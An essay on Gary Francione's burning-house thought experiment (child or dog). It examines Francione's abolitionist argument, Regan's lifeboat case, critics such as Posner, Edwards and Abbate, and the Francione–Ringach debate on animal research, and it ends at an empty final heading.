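# Francione's burning house: saving the child or the dog

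## The burning house and what Francione concludes from it

The burning house is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A house is on fire with a child and a dog inside, and there is time to save only one. Most people say they would save the child, and opponents of animal rights often treat that answer as proof that people may go on eating animals and experimenting on them. Gary L. Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, used the question as the subtitle of his book *Introduction to Animal Rights: Your Child or the Dog?* (2000). He agrees that we may save the child, but denies that anything follows from this about how we may treat animals on farms, in laboratories or in circuses.

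### From sentience to abolition

The objection is to a theory that Francione builds in four steps. He gives a short version in *Animals: Property or Persons?* (2004), which also exists in Spanish as *Animales ¿Propiedad o personas?* (2009).

Francione begins with a man called Simon who proposes to burn a dog with a blowtorch because he enjoys it. Nearly everyone thinks this is wrong, and would still think so if Simon did it in secret, if the dog were a stray, or if Simon were charming to every human he met. So the objection must rest mainly on what the blowtorch does to the dog, rather than on other people's feelings or somebody's ownership of the dog. The dog can be wronged in this way because it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences such as pain and pleasure. Francione thinks sentience is enough for moral status, which a being has when its interests count morally for its own sake.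 Language and abstract reasoning add nothing to that status. In the book's appendix, which his website carries as Abolitionist Approach's *Excerpt from Introduction to Animal Rights*, he says he does not know whether insects are sentient, but that doubt about ants does not excuse anyone from obligations to cows.

Francione also argues that sentience gives an animal an interest in staying alive. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian who made suffering the test of whether a being matters, thought that animals lose nothing by a quick death because they do not look ahead. Francione answers that pain and pleasure evolved as means of survival, and that an animal gnawing off its own leg to escape a trap accepts terrible pain to live. On his view, then, the dog left in the burning house also loses something.

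The second step is the principle of equal consideration, the rule that we treat similar interests similarly unless there is a morally sound reason not to. A dog and a child both have an interest in not suffering, and a difference of species is not by itself a reason to count one interest and ignore the other. The principle does not require treating dogs and children identically.

Francione next considers animals' status as property. British and American laws have forbidden "unnecessary" suffering to animals for about two centuries, but he argues that in practice suffering counts as necessary whenever it benefits an owner. He compares these laws to those that claimed to protect slaves in the United States. North Carolina set the same penalty for murdering a slave as for murdering a free person, but made exceptions for slaves who resisted their owners and for slaves who died under "moderate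 correction". He concludes that a being owned by someone else will nearly always lose when a court or an owner weighs its interests. By Francione's account, Cass Sunstein objected in *Slaughterhouse Jive*, his review of the book in The New Republic, that an owner need not treat an animal as a mere instrument. Francione thinks the record of the welfare laws answers this objection.

Equal consideration therefore requires one basic right, the right not to be property, which means not to be treated exclusively as a means to others' ends. A right in this sense protects an interest even when other people would gain by overriding it. We already recognise this right in every human, whatever their abilities. For example, nobody may force a person with a severe cognitive disability to donate organs. Any trait we might cite to exclude animals from the right, such as sophisticated self-consciousness,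 is one that some humans also lack. That leaves only species as a dividing line, and Francione calls drawing the line there speciesism, giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

The last step in Francione's argument is abolition. If animals have this right, people must end institutional animal use, the organised use of animals for food, clothing, research or entertainment. Larger cages would not be enough, just as a slave remained a slave if his owner beat him three times a week instead of five. In *One right for all*, a 2005 comment piece in New Scientist, Francione adds that people should care for the domestic animals now alive and stop producing more. This is a very large demand, since by the figures he cites, about eight billion animals are killed for food each year in the United States alone.

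### The inference from rescue to use

Francione's theory is demanding, and a case in his essay seems to offer a quick refutation. A human and an animal are in a burning house, and there is time to save only one. Francione says we may choose the human. He adds that choices in such emergencies are ultimately arbitrary and that general principles of conduct will not settle them.

Francione says only that the rescuer *may* save the human. The right not to be property gives no reason why the rescuer *must*, since someone who carried out the dog and left the child would have treated neither as a resource. Many readers who accept the permission will also want an obligation to save the child, but they would have to justify it on other moral grounds.

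The argument Francione rejects runs like this:

1. In the fire we may save the human and leave the animal.
2. So human interests outrank animal interests.
3. So animals are resources, and people may use them.

He answers with two parallels in which humans take the animal's place. In the first, the house holds a young child and an old person who will soon die of natural causes anyway. We may save the child, who has a whole life ahead, but nobody concludes that we may enslave old people or use them for target practice. The parallel shows that a reason to save one party over another does not justify using the other, even when that reason is a fact about the party left behind.

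The second parallel concerns killing. A critic might say that the fire understates what we may do to animals, since the rescuer only leaves the dog behind, whereas we may kill an animal when a human life is at stake. Francione agrees that we may kill a wild animal that is about to attack a friend. But we may also kill a deranged man who is about to murder the friend, and this does not permit us to take organs from deranged people. So being allowed to kill in defence does not mean we may kill for benefit.

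The reason is that someone who uses a victim benefits from the victim's existence, while the agent in either emergency does not. Someone who shoots an attacker would be just as well off if the attacker had never come, and the rescuer at the fire would be glad to learn that the dog was not inside. But a person who wants organs needs somebody to take them from, just as people who want meat or leather need an animal.

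### Is Posner an example?

In a note to the essay, Francione names Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, as someone who argues that because we are justified in preferring humans in conflicts, we are justified in treating animals as things. Francione cites *Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner* (Singer and Posner, 2001), an exchange of letters in the online magazine Slate. Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, opened the exchange by saying that equal pains matter equally, whatever species feels them.

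Posner replied with the example of a dog that threatens a human infant. The only way to stop the dog from biting is to cause it severe pain, more than the bite would cause the infant. Under Singer's principle, he said, we would have to let the dog bite, while any normal person would think it "monstrous to spare the dog". He concluded that membership in the human species is morally relevant, and that we should reject any philosophy that implies otherwise.

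The attribution is unfair as it stands, because Posner asserts neither the premise nor the conclusion that Francione attributes to him. In his second letter, he says he does not claim that our preference for humans is justified, only that it is a deeply rooted fact that philosophy cannot change. He also does not say that animals are things. He calls gratuitous cruelty wrong, accepts that people should bear some costs to reduce the suffering of animals on farms and in laboratories, and favours gentler methods of producing meat if they cost little.

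Francione's side has some support. Posner does not keep to his disclaimer, because he repeats in the same letter that it is *wrong* to give a dog's pain as much weight as an infant's, which is a moral judgement and not just a report of how people feel. He would also leave farming methods to public opinion and consumer choice, so the practices Francione wants to abolish could continue. But he bases that position on a dislike of coercion and a low opinion of moral argument, not on the example of the dog and the infant. The philosopher Óscar Horta makes a different and stronger criticism of Posner, that he lets judgements about particular cases stand as though general principles had no bearing on them.

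Posner's case does challenge Francione's belief in equal consideration, but part of its force may come from the dog being the attacker. We might also hurt a deranged adult more than his bite would hurt the baby. If so, the dog's role as attacker explains our reaction at least as well as its species does. A better test would be a choice between a small pain for an infant and a greater pain for a dog that had threatened nobody. Posner is confident that people would still spare the human, and he may be right. But that would show only that we give an animal's pain less weight than a human's, which is far from treating the animal as a thing.

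Singer had already separated the two matters in his opening letter. He accepted that we may give greater weight to saving the lives of beings with normal human mental abilities, but called the value of a life "a separate issue from our decisions about practices that inflict suffering".

### Failing to rescue and using

Francione's version of that separation depends on what the right not to be property covers. In the appendix on Abolitionist Approach, he asks whether animal rights would oblige us to protect animals from every harm, including harm from other animals. He answers no, because the same right does not give humans such protection. The law forbids Simon to own John, but it does not generally require Jane, a bystander, to stop Simon from hurting John. Francione says that American law generally does not require a passerby even to roll over a person who has passed out face down in a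 puddle and is drowning.

The law gives little support here, since most people would think the passer-by who walked on had done something dreadful. Even so, the passer-by did not treat the drowning person as property, which is all Francione's argument needs. Leaving the dog in the fire may be sad, or even blameworthy if there was time to save both, but it does not use the dog for anything.

Another reason the right not to be used cannot include a general right to be rescued is that rights to rescue can conflict. Everyone can respect the right not to be used for everyone else at the same time, by refraining from using them, but nobody can honour two rights to rescue when there are two in the house and time to save only one. If the dog's death in the fire showed that the dog had no rights, the old person's death would show the same about the old person. In a later set of lecture slides, *The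 Philosophy of Animal Rights*, Francione accordingly describes the right as not absolute and its protection as limited.

His account leaves room for special duties, however, and the dog may be owed one. Jane may stand aside only if she has no relationship with John that would oblige her to help. Elsewhere in the appendix, Francione says that parents owe care to their children because they brought them into existence. He also thinks people should look after the domestic animals they have made dependent on them. So the owner outside the burning house probably owes something to the dog that a passing stranger does not. The owner has a special duty to the child as well, and the fire makes it impossible to fulfill both.

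Francione also distinguishes using animals from causing harm that people foresee but do not intend. Ploughing a field for vegetables will kill some animals, just as building a road will lead to some human deaths. He sees a fundamental difference between accepting such deaths as a side effect and choosing individuals to kill, and he does not think road deaths justify murder.

### Why is the dog in the house?

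Having separated rescue from use, Francione can distinguish true conflicts between humans and animals from false ones. A true conflict is an emergency in which their interests clash and the person choosing did not create the clash by treating one party as a resource. A false conflict exists only because people have already treated animals as resources. In the appendix, Francione allows us to prefer the human in an emergency "where we have not manufactured that conflict in the first place".

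Francione thinks most of what people call conflicts with animals are false conflicts. We breed billions of sentient animals to kill them, and then ask how to balance their interests against ours. Someone deciding whether to eat a hamburger or go to a rodeo faces no emergency. The animal's interest is at stake only because we have already decided to use animals in ways we would never permit for humans. He says the same of medical experiments, where the human interest is much weightier and the dispute is therefore harder.

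Abolition would not end true conflicts. Deer would still eat garden shrubs, rabbits would eat crops, and wild animals would occasionally attack people. Francione asks for a good-faith effort to apply equal consideration in these cases, though he concedes that comparing interests across species is difficult. He would generally rule out lethal means wherever we would rule them out in a conflict among humans.

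In West Side Spirit's profile *Gary L. Francione, the Animal Rights Movement's Contrarian* (2015), written when the book came out, Francione asks why the animal is in the burning house in the first place and who is responsible. A dog is usually there because people breed dogs, sell them and keep them as property, which Francione objects to as he objects to farming. In Abolitionist Approach's *Animal Rights and Domesticated Nonhumans*, he extends his call to stop producing domesticated animals to companion animals, and admits that this troubles some animal advocates. He lived with seven rescued dogs when he wrote the book, and said that if only two dogs remained in the world, he would not favour breeding them.

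Francione treats the fire as a true emergency in his essay, and that seems right about the moment of choice. His question about the house concerns the years before the fire, so it does not make the emergency less real. Suppose a factory owner locks the workers in and the building catches fire. The owner has to decide whom to pull out first, and must also answer for locking them in. The two need separate judgements, and a defensible choice about whom to rescue would not excuse the locking. With the dog, much depends on the household. A family that bought a puppy from a breeder had some part in bringing the situation about, whereas someone who took in an abandoned dog did not.

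### Changing who is inside

In the same profile, Francione varies the occupants. The choice might be between a beloved family pet and Hitler, between a healthy puppy and a terminally ill person with a day or two to live, or between a million puppies and one human. The profile leaves these cases as questions, but even so, each weakens the assumption that the human must always come first.

The rejected inference also fails in reverse, since someone who saves the pet in the Hitler variant does not conclude that humans are resources for dogs. Hitler is a special case because he has forfeited his claim to rescue, but this means that facts other than species can decide whom to save. The million puppies raise the question of numbers, as did Posner. He asked whether a person who had to kill either one human or 101 chimpanzees should kill the human, supposing a human life is worth a hundred times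 a chimpanzee's. Singer replied that his position does not require adding up mental abilities in this way.

These variants bear on whether saving the human is speciesist. Francione says it need not be, because the choice may rest on many reasons other than prejudice about species, and he cites pages 159 to 162 of the book for the argument. Kinship is the most obvious one. The blog Animal Ethics says that a person who saves a human because that human is a child or a friend has not favoured *Homo sapiens* as such. It adds that Singer and Tom Regan, whose own test case puts a dog in a lifeboat, would both save the human without being speciesists.

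"Need not be" is a modest claim, and it doesn't settle why people actually choose as they do. The case of the puppy and the dying stranger tests it best, because neither is the rescuer's kin and the puppy has more years left to live. A rescuer who still picks the stranger must have some further reason, which might be the stranger's family or what the stranger could still do with two days. If the rescuer would make the same choice with every such reason removed, then the choice depends on species alone and fits Francione's definition of speciesism.

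### How far the parallel reaches

The same variant exposes a weakness in the comparison between the child and the old person. That choice depends on how many years each has left. A rescuer who prefers a child to a man of ninety may well prefer a healthy woman of forty to a child with a week to live. The preference for humans over dogs is much less flexible. Most people would save almost any human before a dog, including the man of ninety, whom a young dog might outlive. A critic can therefore say that Francione has compared a choice between equals with a choice between unequals. Enslaving the old man would be wrong because he is the child's moral equal, but whether the dog is anyone's moral equal is the question in dispute.

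This is a good reply, so the parallel cannot establish equal moral status. But the parallel still proves that the original argument is invalid. "We may save A and leave B, so we may use B" has a true premise and a false conclusion when B is the old man. To reach the conclusion about dogs, the argument needs another premise, that beings who rank below humans in a rescue have no protection against use. The fire provides no evidence for that premise, however strongly people feel about whom to save.

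The subtitle refers to *your* child, which suggests a closer human parallel. A parent would save that child over almost any stranger, young or old, yet nobody infers that parents may farm strangers. A consistent, strong preference for one individual is therefore compatible with the other's full right not to be used. The parallel is imperfect, because a firefighter with no tie to either would also save the child before the dog, but would have no similar reason to favour one stranger's child over another's. This impartial preference for humans seems to be some evidence of a difference in status.

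The critic may then fall back on the claim that animals have a right not to be used, but a weaker one than humans have, which gives way when enough is at stake for people. Neither of Francione's parallels rules this out. The claim would do little to defend the farmer or the circus owner, since a right that gave way to a taste for hamburgers would hardly be a right. The serious test of the claim is whether it holds when human lives depend on using animals.

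## The dog in Regan's lifeboat and the reasons for saving the human

Most people think a firefighter with no tie to either a child or a dog should save the child first. Francione permits this choice but doesn't thereby explain why it seems so clear. Tom Regan, an American philosopher who also wanted to abolish institutional animal use, offered an explanation in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He imagines four normal adults and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four, and says that if all five will die unless one goes into the sea, it should be the dog.

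### Equal individuals, unequal losses

Regan holds that every "subject-of-a-life" has rights. According to the definition Edwards quotes in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth* (1993), such a being has beliefs, desires, memory, emotions and a sense of its own future. It can act to get what it wants, and its life goes well or badly for it, regardless of its usefulness to others. This is a stricter requirement than Francione's, which is sentience. Regan is confident that normal mammals aged a year or more qualify, and he gives many other animals the benefit of the doubt.

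Every subject-of-a-life has inherent value, the value an individual has in itself, apart from its usefulness or the quality of its experiences. Inherent value does not come in degrees, so the dog has as much of it as anyone else in the boat. Experiences such as pleasure and satisfaction have a separate kind of value, which Regan calls intrinsic, and one life can contain far more of it than another. The philosopher R. G. Frey objected that some human lives go too badly to be as valuable as others. In the preface to a new edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) replies that Frey confuses the two kinds of value. Regan agrees that some lives are less valuable than others, but says the individuals who live them have equal inherent value.

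Inherent value gives its holders a right to respectful treatment, and so a right not to be harmed merely because others would benefit. In the lifeboat, someone with that right will die whatever anyone does. Regan has two rules for such cases. Under the miniride principle, we should harm the few rather than the many if each individual would suffer a comparable harm. Under the worse-off principle, if the harms are not comparable, we should spare those who would each suffer the greater harm, however many others would be harmed instead.

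The choice then depends on who would lose more by dying. Regan treats death as the loss of opportunities for satisfaction, and thinks the loss grows with the number and variety of those opportunities. Abbate's *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* (2015) cites Regan's example of a woman who dies in her prime, which he says is a greater harm to her than death would be to her senile mother. He also thinks no reasonable person would deny that any of the four adults has more to lose than the dog. If so, the dog should be thrown overboard under the worse-off principle.

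Regan is inconsistent about how strong this verdict is. Under the worse-off principle, we *ought* to sacrifice the dog. But in a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to a review by Singer, he says only that throwing the dog overboard would not be wrong. In the 2004 preface he again says that the dog should go. The principle supports this stronger verdict, which goes well beyond Francione's view that we may save the human.

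### A million dogs

In the same letter, Regan says it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four humans. Suppose, for illustration, that a human loses 100 units by dying and a dog loses 10. If we add up the losses, ten dogs lose as much as one human, so we should save eleven dogs rather than one human. Regan instead compares the human with each dog separately, so the comparison is always 100 against 10, however many dogs there are.

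Regan's reason, given in the 2004 preface, is that no individual bears the total harm of a million dogs' deaths (Trindade and Cardoso 2012, *O dilema do bote salva-vidas*). Each dog loses only its own life, and no dog loses as much as the human would. Regan also accepts the reverse, that it would not be wrong to sacrifice a million humans if each had less to lose than one dog.

The rule has a worse consequence among humans. Regan defines comparable harms as those that reduce welfare *equally*. In a choice between saving one person aged thirty and a hundred people aged thirty-one, all with otherwise similar prospects, the worse-off principle would require us to sacrifice the hundred if death harmed the younger person slightly more. If the losses were exactly equal, the miniride principle would require us to save the hundred. Such a small difference should not decide whether a hundred people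 live. Regan could treat roughly equal harms as comparable, which would save the hundred and still let the dogs drown, since each dog's loss is 10 against the human's 100. But then a vague line between roughly equal and unequal harms would determine whether the numbers matter a great deal or not at all.

Daniel Kary has argued both for and against Regan's verdict on the million dogs. *Direct Moral Standing and Regan's Lifeboat Cases* (2018) concludes that the verdict is wrong, because humans and their experiences are more valuable than dogs and theirs, but not immeasurably so. *Regan's Lifeboat Case and the Additive Assumption* (2020) defends the verdict, arguing that dogs' experiences are too alike for their value to add up. Kary finds that defence unconvincing in *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024). It does look weak, since a dog's loss in dying is no smaller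 when other dogs lose something similar.

None of this affects the choice between one child and one dog. Someone who thinks numbers count can still save the child from Francione's burning house, and would only have to switch to saving the puppies at some number below a million.

### Does the ranking stay in the lifeboat?

Francione thinks Regan's solution endangers the equality that Regan's theory depends on. He made the objection in *Comparable Harm and Equal Inherent Value* (1995) and kept it in *Animals as Persons* (2008), from which Trindade and Cardoso reconstruct it. If death always harms humans more because of their species, he argues, then Regan has found a principled way to separate humans from other animals, and animals will lose every such conflict, whatever the details. If the difference justifies killing a million dogs to save one human, Francione doubts that Regan can confine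 it to the lifeboat, because it may also justify institutional animal use, at least in exceptional circumstances.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the worse-off principle, which does not mention species, as the reverse case with a million humans shows. The principle also would not decide every conflict in favor of humans, because it compares what each party stands to lose. If a farmer could save part of a crop only by killing a deer, and the farmer stood to lose 3 units and the deer 10, the principle would protect the deer.

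In the 2004 preface, Regan grants that human life can have a richness that other animals' lives lack, but says this doesn't justify exploiting them. Exploitation violates the right to respectful treatment, so it doesn't matter who would lose more. In the lifeboat, by contrast, everyone faces the same danger and nobody forced the dog aboard. Singer doubted that this distinction would rule out every possible animal experiment, but it does rule out farms and circuses, where people put the animals at risk for their own benefit.

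The rest of the objection is still serious. When a normal human and a dog both face death, Regan decides in advance that the human should be saved, and he bases this on a claim about dogs' lives for which he offers little evidence.

### What death costs a dog

Edwards describes a counterexample by the philosopher Judith Barad-Andrade. The four humans work on the same assembly line, have no companions, are cynical about life and spend their free time watching television. The dog has a human family and a litter of puppies at home, loves long walks and meeting new creatures, and recently rescued a young friend from a burning building. The dog seems to have the better life. Regan could reply that he counts opportunities, and that the workers could still switch off the television and make friends.

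Another critic, Steve Sapontzis, argued that dogs have the same possible sources of satisfaction as rational humans. By Abbate's account, Regan replied in 2004 that rational beings have a further and higher source, the satisfaction of thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate objects mainly to what this implies for humans. Suppose that four comfortable academics who have studied ethics for years share a lifeboat with a woman who has devoted her life to fighting her own oppression. The struggle has left her angry, with little compassion and no time for plays or novels. The woman would drown if the person with the fewest opportunities for satisfaction had to be sacrificed.

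Abbate therefore wants Regan to stop ranking lives, and doubts that we can rank them. Humans and dogs each enjoy things that the other cannot, and nobody is well placed to judge between them.

The lifeboat of academics is a strong argument against Regan's list of higher satisfactions, but it does not show that we can never compare deaths. Michael (1997), in *Environmental Egalitarianism and 'Who do you Save?' Dilemmas*, points out that we regularly do, as when we judge that death would benefit an elderly person in endless pain. Length of life is also much easier to compare than richness. If a child has seventy years ahead and a dog has ten, each of the dog's years would have to be worth seven of the child's for their losses to be equal. That is possible, but we have no reason to believe it. Abbate's doubt matters much more when the human is eighty and the dog is young.

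Edwards accepts that a typical human loses more satisfaction by dying than a dog does, but says Regan leaves out that death also destroys the individual's inherent value. If the dog and the human have equal inherent value, they lose it equally. On this view, the right way to choose between them is to draw straws.

That conclusion does not follow so easily. Suppose each death also destroys 1,000 units of inherent value. The human then loses 1,100 and the dog 1,010, so the human still loses more. Regan would refuse to add the two kinds of value, but he could say that the human and the dog have equal inherent value, so the difference in satisfaction decides which to save. Michael defends him similarly, arguing that when we must harm one of two equals, respect for both requires us to do the lesser harm, and that this does not commit Regan to a general duty to produce as much satisfaction as possible.

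Edwards anticipates the tie-break and objects that it turns individuals back into mere "receptacles" of good experiences, which Regan wanted to avoid. The objection has some force. Many people would give the last ventilator to a patient of twenty rather than one of ninety, without thinking the older patient any less of a person. Far fewer would choose between two patients of twenty by asking which one enjoys life more. Remaining years seem a fair basis for choosing between equals, but richness of experience, which Regan relies on, does not. Edwards would instead give up equal inherent value and say that the dog has less of it, because being a subject-of-a-life comes in degrees.

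### Throwing the dog overboard

Regan's lifeboat also differs from the fire in that passengers who throw a dog into the sea kill it, while a rescuer who leaves a dog in a burning house fails to save it. Michael avoids this difference by changing the case so that someone safely aboard decides who gets the last place.

The difference matters a great deal when the victims are human. A hospital may give its last bed to the younger of two patients, but most people would be horrified if passengers threw the oldest person out of a lifeboat. Regan's principle seems to recommend this if everyone will otherwise drown and the oldest has the least to lose. So anyone who would throw out the dog but not the senile mother must have a reason besides how much each would lose.

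Killing the dog is easier to defend because it would have died anyway. The passengers also do not use it for anything, since they would be better off if it had never come aboard. Abbate, in *Animal Rights and the Duty to Harm*, argues that respect for rights is compatible, under certain conditions, with intentionally harming some individuals to prevent serious harm to others. But we can answer Francione's question about the fire without settling whether killing the dog is permissible, because leaving it could be permissible even if killing it were not.

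Eating the dog would be different, because that would be using it. Francione says in Abolitionist Approach's *Why I Did Not Sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation* that eating animal foods is necessary only for people under real compulsion, such as those starving on a desert island or adrift in a lifeboat. He may mean that compulsion excuses them, not that it makes the act right. In a human version of this case, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder in 1884 for killing and eating a cabin boy.

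### Grounds for saving the child

The greater loss Regan cites is only one possible reason to save the child. The alternatives lead to the same choice between a healthy child and a dog, but to different conclusions about other humans and about whether the rescuer *must* save the human or merely may.

If the reason for saving the child is that the child would lose more by dying, then saving the child is normally required, and a stranger's child counts as much as one's own. Singer's version of the argument gives weight to the plans that death cuts off. A newborn has formed no plans, so on this version it may lose less than an adult, even though it has the longest future. A person with a severe cognitive disability may have no more opportunities for satisfaction than the dog, in which case greater loss gives no reason to prefer the human and could even favour the dog. Singer accepts that it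 may sometimes be right to let such a person die.

Michael thinks greater loss must be the reason for saving the human, because we would save the human in almost every version of the case, whoever the human is, and no other factor seems to be present in all of them. But this evidence counts against greater loss as the reason, since we would save even a man of ninety, who has little left to lose. The reason for such a consistent preference should apply consistently across the cases, whereas the size of the human's loss varies.

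Higher moral status would be a more reliable reason for saving the human. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that beings with more sophisticated minds have a higher status, and that the same harm counts for more when they suffer it. Suppose the man of ninety and a dog would each lose 10 units by dying, and his losses count five times as much as the dog's. His death then counts as 50 and the dog's as 10, so we ought to save him even if he is a stranger. The hard cases are humans without sophisticated minds. Kagan suggests that an infant's potential may raise its status, and that a severely impaired person may gain some status because he or she could have been a person in the full sense. This would put both above the dog but below other humans, which many people will find hard to accept. It is also unclear why what someone could have been should matter so much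 to how we treat them now.

A special tie to a human is a reason to save them regardless of disability. Parents must save their own child, including an infant or a child with a severe impairment, and how much the child stands to lose hardly matters. But special ties don't explain why we should save a stranger over a dog, and they can even favor the dog. If the dog is mine and the child is not, I have the closer relationship with the dog, but most people would still say I must save the child.

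One could extend the tie to all humans. Michael discusses James Sterba's argument that members of every species favour their own when basic needs are at stake, so humans may do the same. This would cover infants, impaired people and strangers equally, but it would only permit us to favour humans, not require it. Michael replies that animals are not moral agents, so their behaviour is a poor guide to ours, and that caring more about humans because they are human is a benevolent form of speciesism.

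A rescuer might instead argue that we know more about the human's loss. We have a fair idea of what a human loses by dying and what the family will suffer, but a much poorer idea of what the dog loses. That could make it reasonable to save the human without claiming that the dog's life is worth less. But this argument only permits saving the human and doesn't require it, because the dog may be losing more than we realise. The argument is also weaker for infants and people with severe impairments than for other strangers, because their experience can be almost as hard to imagine as a dog's. Someone who has lived with a dog for ten years may know that dog better than they know a neighbour's newborn.

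Finally, the choice may be arbitrary, a pick between two beings with equal claims. This treats infants, impaired people and strangers alike, because it permits saving any of them but requires saving none, so it also permits leaving the child. It also fits poorly with what people do. Someone who picks arbitrarily should sometimes pick the dog, and a person who saved the human in a thousand fires would clearly be following a rule. If a rescuer always saved white people before black people and called each choice arbitrary, nobody would believe it.

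### Which grounds can Francione accept?

Francione can easily accept special ties as a reason for saving the human, since he already holds that parents owe care to their children. He can also accept the appeal to knowledge, because it concerns the limits of what the rescuer knows and does not rank the victims. He himself describes the choice in these emergencies as arbitrary. All three positions leave a passing stranger free to save the dog.

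Francione must reject higher status as a reason for saving the human, though he allows species and ability to matter for some purposes. In *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism*, Francione (1997) says that recognising animals as persons leaves open what further rights they have, and that we may give a mathematics scholarship to the better mathematician, but this does not entitle us to enslave the other candidate. He does not let mental ability decide who gets a scarce place in a lifeboat. Mathematical ability is relevant to a mathematics scholarship, but he denies that it has anything to do with a sentient being's interest in staying alive.

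Greater loss is a more complicated reason for saving the human. Francione rejects the general claim that humans lose more by dying, yet his own parallel of the child and the old person compares losses, because it relies on the child having a whole life ahead. He could consistently accept this reason if he counted years and applied the same test to everyone, whatever their species. The firefighter would then have a strong reason, and perhaps a duty, to save almost any child before almost any dog, and this wouldn't require ranking their minds. But a young dog might sometimes have a better claim than a man of ninety, and Francione would have to accept that or find another reason to save the man.

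## Whether animal research is a burning house

Medical research is the hardest case for the right not to be property, because sick people may die if nobody experiments on animals. Francione debated animal research at Rutgers on 8 March 2011 with Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who thinks medical researchers sometimes face a choice like the one in the burning house. Francione announced beforehand, in The Abolitionist Approach's *Debate*, that he would argue against using animals in experiments or in any other context.

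### The coin toss

Ringach described the evening in *The Human or the Mouse?*, a post on Speaking of Research, a blog that defends animal research. He had asked who would toss a coin to decide whether to save a human or a mouse from a burning house. By his account, Francione and about five of the 120 people in the audience were prepared to.

This is surprising, because Francione chooses the human in his book. Ringach (2011), in *The Use of Nonhuman Animals in Biomedical Research*, quotes Francione's explanation that he understands better what is at stake for the human than for the dog. Ringach also complains that neither Francione nor Regan seems ready to toss a coin. But Ringach wrote the article in the autumn of 2010, so it does not contradict his later report of the debate.

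Francione may not have changed his mind either. An audience member, commenting on Ringach's post, recalled that he had asked what people *would* do, not what they *may* do. She said she would save the human out of attachment, but thought a coin toss was permissible. Francione, who calls the choice arbitrary, could consistently say the same.

The two men argued again in the comments on Speaking of Research's *The moral relevance of human intelligence* (2012). Ringach brought up the coin twice, and Francione did not respond to it. Francione did dispute Ringach's recollection that he had said he would oppose treating a friend who had HIV with medicine derived from animal research. He said he did not remember saying this and had misspoken if he did. His silence about the coin is weak evidence that he had accepted the toss in some form, but the claim still rests on Ringach's account.

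### From the fire to unequal status

Ringach's argument has five steps:

1. We may save a child rather than a mouse from a fire, and may do so every time.
2. If the child and the mouse had equal moral status, we would have to toss a fair coin.
3. So they do not have equal status.
4. Animals are not mere things either, so their status lies somewhere between a rock's and a human's.
5. Every theory that puts it there allows some experiments on animals.

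Ringach's argument is better than the one Francione rejects, which infers directly from our choice to rescue the human that we may use animals. Ringach treats the choice in the fire as evidence that the animal has lower moral status, and then uses that lower status to defend experiments. Francione's point that saving the human does not entitle him to experiment on dogs therefore doesn't address this argument, and Ringach calls it a straw man. Ringach favours a sliding scale, on which a being's interests count for more if it has a more complex mental and social life. Humans come first, followed by great apes, dolphins and monkeys, with rodents and insects much lower down.

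The second step is weak. Two children have equal status, but a father may save his own without tossing a coin. Ringach also supplies a counterexample when he quotes Regan to show that humans and animals have different interests in life. Regan claims that death would harm any human more than it would harm a dog, but he also thinks the two have equal inherent value. If Regan is right on both points, we should save the human every time even though neither has a higher status. To rule this out, Ringach needs a case in which the human has less to lose and we would still save the human. The man of ninety and the young dog may be such a case, so the fire remains some evidence for unequal status.

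Ringach's objection is stronger against Francione's own explanation, that he understands the human's loss more fully. Ringach says that once we recognise this as our own limitation, we can overcome it by tossing the coin. Suppose a human loses 100 units by dying, and a dog loses anywhere from 10 to 190 units, with high figures as likely as low ones. Our ignorance about the dog then gives us no reason to favour the human, though we might still be free to do so. It would give us a reason only if we thought the dog's loss was probably smaller, which Francione does not want to say.

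### What lower status would permit

Suppose the fire does show that the dog has a lower status. The difference could still be small, because a rescuer who can save only one needs little reason to choose between them. If the child's interests counted for 100 and the dog's for 99, the rescuer should still save the child. But that difference would not justify killing a healthy dog to save the child, since killing normally needs a much stronger justification than failing to rescue. Ringach could reply that many people would save one child before a large number of mice, so the difference must be large. Even then, graded status is compatible with animals having a weak claim to rescue but a strong right not to be used.

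Ringach denies that animals have rights for a separate reason, which he shares with the philosopher Carl Cohen. They think rights exist only among beings who can recognise one another's claims as members of a moral community. This argument does not depend on the burning house, and it makes it hard to explain why humans who cannot recognise anyone's claims have rights.

Francione pressed this difficulty in the 2012 comments. He described a sentient human who lives in an "eternal present", cannot recover and has no family, and whose death in a secret experiment would directly benefit a normal human. He asked whether Ringach would perform the experiment. Ringach doubted that such conditions would ever hold outside a philosophy textbook, but said that if they did, and the person had the mind of a mouse, he would perform it. Francione said he would not kill one mouse to cure cancer.

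Most people would reject both answers. That is awkward for Francione, but it also damages Ringach's argument, because he asks us to reject equal status for conflicting with what the vast majority of people believe. He tries to protect impaired humans by judging interests according to what is normal for a species, and by describing humanity as a family whose members have special ties. Special ties may explain why we rescue humans first, but they do not obviously permit experiments on anyone outside the family. For example, a mother may save her son from a fire instead of a stranger, but this does not entitle her to take the stranger's kidney for him.

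Abbate makes a similar distinction in the comments on Speaking of Research's *(Some) animal rights philosophers say the darndest things!*. She thinks her duty not to harm a cat is the same as her duty not to harm a human, but that she also has a special duty to assist her own cat. Ringach asked why he couldn't likewise regard all of mankind as his extended family and help it by fighting disease. He can, but on Abbate's view he would have to do it without harming others.

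The burning house also involves only a choice between deaths, whereas experiments often cause pain too. Ringach argues that a mother dying of cancer suffers in ways a mouse cannot, because she knows her children will grow up without her. Francione replies that a simpler mind can make some suffering worse. He knows that a painful visit to the dentist will end and is for his own good, but a mouse in an experiment knows neither. Both points seem right, so we can't judge how much a being will suffer in a particular experiment from its place on Ringach's scale.

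Someone who accepts that animals have lower status still has to decide which experiments that permits. The bioethicist Robert Streiffer argues that research which harms and kills animals needs some prospect of improving someone's well-being, not just of producing knowledge. In *Extending a Public Conversation on the Ethics of Animal Research* (2013), he defends his vote against a monkey anxiety study whose data he did not think valuable enough to justify the harm. He also notes that Ringach's article gives no example of real animal research that would be unethical. Someone could therefore accept the sliding scale, which supports "some experiments," and still oppose much of what laboratories do.

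### The pig's heart valve

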